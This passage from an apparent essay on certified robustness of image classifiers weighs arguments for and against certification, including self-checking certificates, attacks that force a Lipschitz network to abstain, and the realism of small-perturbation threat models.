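Mangal and colleagues defend certification but also list objections to it. One is that companies deploy networks even though adversarial examples exist, and few use certified defences. Another is that an attacker limited to a small ε is unrealistic, because real attackers need not keep their changes small and many cannot set every pixel as they like.

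Advocates of certification argue mainly that it ends the cycle of defences being published and then broken by new attacks. The history of *Ensemble everything everywhere* supports them. The argument is weaker as a case against adversarial training, whose results have changed much less under better attacks.

They also stress that a network can check its own certificate in use and abstain when the check fails. Suppose a network receives an image that an attacker may have changed by up to ε. If the received image has a certified radius above ε, the original image lies within that radius and must have the same predicted class. One can therefore know that the attack did not change the prediction without seeing the original. Attacked accuracy on a test set does not provide this assurance for an individual image.

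But an attacker can also try to make the network decline to answer. In a Lipschitz network, a perturbation of size ε can reduce the certified radius by up to ε, so an image is safe from this attack only if its original radius is at least 2ε. For the best LipNeXt, 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images are correct and certified at 36/255, and 68.6% at 72/255. An attacker with ε = 36/255 might therefore make the network decline on a further 13% of images without being able to make it give a wrong answer on them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the network declines, since a radiologist can read a scan instead but a moving car has less time to respond.

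Mangal and colleagues reply to the objection that small perturbations are unrealistic by saying that nobody can formally define when images mean the same thing. Resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement that we can define and check, and they argue that meeting it also brings other benefits, such as features that make more sense to people. It seems reasonable to expect a trustworthy classifier to pass this test. But a classifier that passes it at 36/255 can still fail under a sticker, a shadow or a slight rotation, which usually change an image by far more than that.
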